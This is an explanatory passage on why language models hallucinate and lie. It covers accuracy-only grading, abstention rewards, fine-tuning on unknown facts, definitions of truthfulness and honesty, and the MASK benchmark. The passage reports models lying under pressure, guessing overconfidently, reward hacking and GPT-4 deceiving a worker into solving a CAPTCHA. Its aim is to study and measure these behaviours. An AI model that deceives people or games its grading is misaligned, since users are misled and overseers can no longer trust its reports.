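In the peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also applied a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent.

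Without a stated penalty, the method reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When each question included its marking rule, the method improved the scores of all four models at every penalty in the table above. The comparison at a penalty of zero is less informative, because the researchers had each model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

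The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues found that without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, so they would have done better by declining every question. This shows that the models were overconfident, but not whether right-or-wrong tests made them so, because the experiment changed the prompts and the scoring but not the training.

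### Objections and experiments with rewards

According to Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected that users would abandon a chatbot that admitted ignorance even 30% of the time, and that measuring uncertainty could require much more computing. These objections give reason to doubt that companies will adopt the remedy, but they are not evidence against the proposed cause. If users prefer confident answers, developers have another incentive to build models that guess.

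*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) criticises the 2025 paper more directly, for naming both inability and incentives as causes without separating them empirically. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer both kinds, but the honest response to each is different, so a difference in its behaviour would be hard to explain by missing knowledge alone.

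Experiments that change the training reward also give more direct evidence. *KARL* (2026) trained models on Natural Questions with one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. Accuracy rose, but the models entirely stopped abstaining and hallucinated at high rates. The incentive account predicts this, at least when right-or-wrong grading is itself the training reward. Leaderboards influence training less directly, through the choices developers make.

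*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

Choosing the reward is difficult, though. *KARL* describes an "abstention collapse" when a correct answer always earns one point, declining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses one point. A model trained this way may well start to decline everything. Common training methods compare the rewards for several attempts at the same question, so if every attempt declines, the rewards are all equal and the model gets no signal to start answering again. A penalty that works well for scoring a finished model may therefore work badly for training one. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) proposes a repair for collapse under error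 penalties.

### Fine-tuning with new facts

Post-training can also cause errors when developers teach a model facts it did not learn in pretraining. In fine-tuning, they continue training the model on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Researchers had long suspected that if those answers contain facts new to the model, it learns to state things it has no basis for.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples and collected 17 answers per set. If none of the 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other questions.

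The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point where the model did best on a separate set of questions, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of the unknown facts and they had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on the test questions had fallen. A simple formula described the results fairly well:

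accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

*K* and *U* are the shares of the whole dataset made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned in fine-tuning. If half the dataset is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should reach about 40.6% accuracy. Learning the unknown half as well should reduce this to 36.4%.

The largest losses occurred when the dataset contained only unknown facts. On questions the original model had reliably answered, accuracy was 95.6% after the shorter training but 55.8% after 50 passes. A comparable model fine-tuned on facts the original model sometimes got right still scored 97.5% after 50 passes. Fine-tuning on true but unknown facts had made the model fail on questions it could previously answer.

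Gekhman and colleagues measured hallucination by wrong answers and tested one model on short questions. They recommend stopping fine-tuning early or removing unknown facts from the data. A follow-up, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), formulates a "forgetting law" that fits the large loss on familiar questions.

### Untruthful and dishonest statements

So far, the false statements in this section have been failures to give the right answer. A model can also state something false although it gives the right answer in other circumstances. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate three properties:

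- A truthful system states only what is true.
- An honest system states only what it believes.
- An undeluded system believes only what is true.

A system that is honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. If a model has learned the wrong year for the Ebola vaccine and repeats it, the answer is honest but untruthful. A blind guess presented as fact is not honest under this definition, even without intent to mislead, because the model does not believe it.

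Evans and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably determine what every AI system believes. They also warn that if developers reward both honesty and a useful falsehood, training could produce a system that believes the falsehood. They therefore prefer rules based on truthfulness, particularly one against "negligent falsehoods", which are statements a system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

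They define a lie as a false statement selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth, so their definition does not require belief either. They suggest imagining how the statement would change in slightly different circumstances. Suppose a company's sales chatbot claims that its employer made the first approved Ebola vaccine. If it would make the same claim for any employer, regardless of the vaccine's history, the claim depends on the benefit and not on the facts. A guess on a right-or-wrong test is different, because the model earns the point only if the guess is true. The grading rewards accurate answers but not expressions of doubt.

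Developers have not always separated honesty from accuracy in their reports. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues note in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) that Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude described its honesty tests as checking for "accurate and factual information". A model can improve on such a test just by learning more. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 included a clearer case of deception, in which the model pretended to be visually impaired so that a worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots.

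### Comparing answers with and without pressure

MASK tries to measure honesty separately from accuracy, using more than 1,500 examples written with human help. Each concerns a statement that researchers can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test works as follows:

1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to state something false, for instance in a press statement.
2. In separate conversations, it answers neutral questions about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, it also answers two related questions.
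3. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief.
4. A judge model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the claim made under pressure with the belief.

A mismatch counts as a lie. The table applies this rule to a question about the year the Ebola vaccine was approved (2019).

| Neutral answers | Statement under pressure | Is the statement true? | Result |
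|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2019 | 2018 | No | Lie |
| Always 2018 | 2018 | No | Honest but inaccurate |
| Always 2018 | 2019 | Yes | Lie |
| A different year each time | 2018 | No | No belief, so not a lie |
| Always 2019 | Avoids giving a year | No claim | Evasive, not a lie |

If the prompt gives no date, every year in the table is extrinsic under the 2022 rule. But some lies in MASK are intrinsic. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the test's six types of pressure. In one type, private instructions give the model the true facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. A lie about those facts contradicts the prompt, although the model may have read the prompt correctly.

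Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and list individual rates for ten. The share of examples with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 45%. These models date from early 2025 or before, and the prompts were designed to elicit lies, so the rates do not measure how often current models lie in ordinary use.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The scoring method may explain part of the fall in honesty. A model can be scored as lying only if it gives consistent answers to neutral prompts, and larger models did so more often, so a small model could appear more honest because it knows less.

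An instruction to be honest raised the honesty score of Llama 2 7B by 12 percentage points and that of the 13B version by 9, but did not solve the problem. Training that moved the models' internal states towards those that honest prompts produce raised the scores by 7 and 13 points respectively.

### Evidence that a falsehood is deliberate

The usual definition of lying also requires an intention to make someone believe the falsehood. MASK does not test for this intention. Instead, Ren and colleagues built it into the scenarios by choosing prompts whose answers someone could plausibly use to deceive. If a user asks for a misleading press release and the model writes one, the user is not deceived, and it is debatable whether the model or the user is lying.

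A mismatch with neutral answers is also weaker evidence of lying than it seems. The models that Simhi and colleagues tested gave wrong answers to some questions they could otherwise answer correctly, after a change of prompt that didn't ask them to mislead anyone. MASK's comparison could give the same result for a model thrown off by the prompt as for a deceptive one, especially since its pressure prompts differ from its neutral questions in more than the incentive to lie.

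Ren and colleagues tested their labels by asking GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, in a way meant to remove the pressure. Its reports matched the labels in 84% of the clearly honest or dishonest cases. This supports the labels, but a model can recognise a false statement in its earlier reply even if it did not make that statement deliberately.

A better test would keep the prompt's length and story the same and change only who benefits from the falsehood. Suppose a model reliably gives 2019 as the year of the approval when asked neutrally, but says 2018 when an earlier date would help the user's company, 2020 when a later date would help, and 2019 when the date makes no difference. Neither distraction nor lack of knowledge would explain that pattern. It could still reflect a tendency to please the user or follow an implied request, so researchers would also need to vary whether the user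 wants the truth and whether the model has been told to deceive someone else. Written reasoning that mentions the true date and a plan to hide it would strengthen the case that the falsehood was deliberate, although developers do not always make such reasoning available. If changing the model's internal representation of the incentive changed the date it gave but not its neutral answer, that would be evidence that the incentive had caused the false statement.
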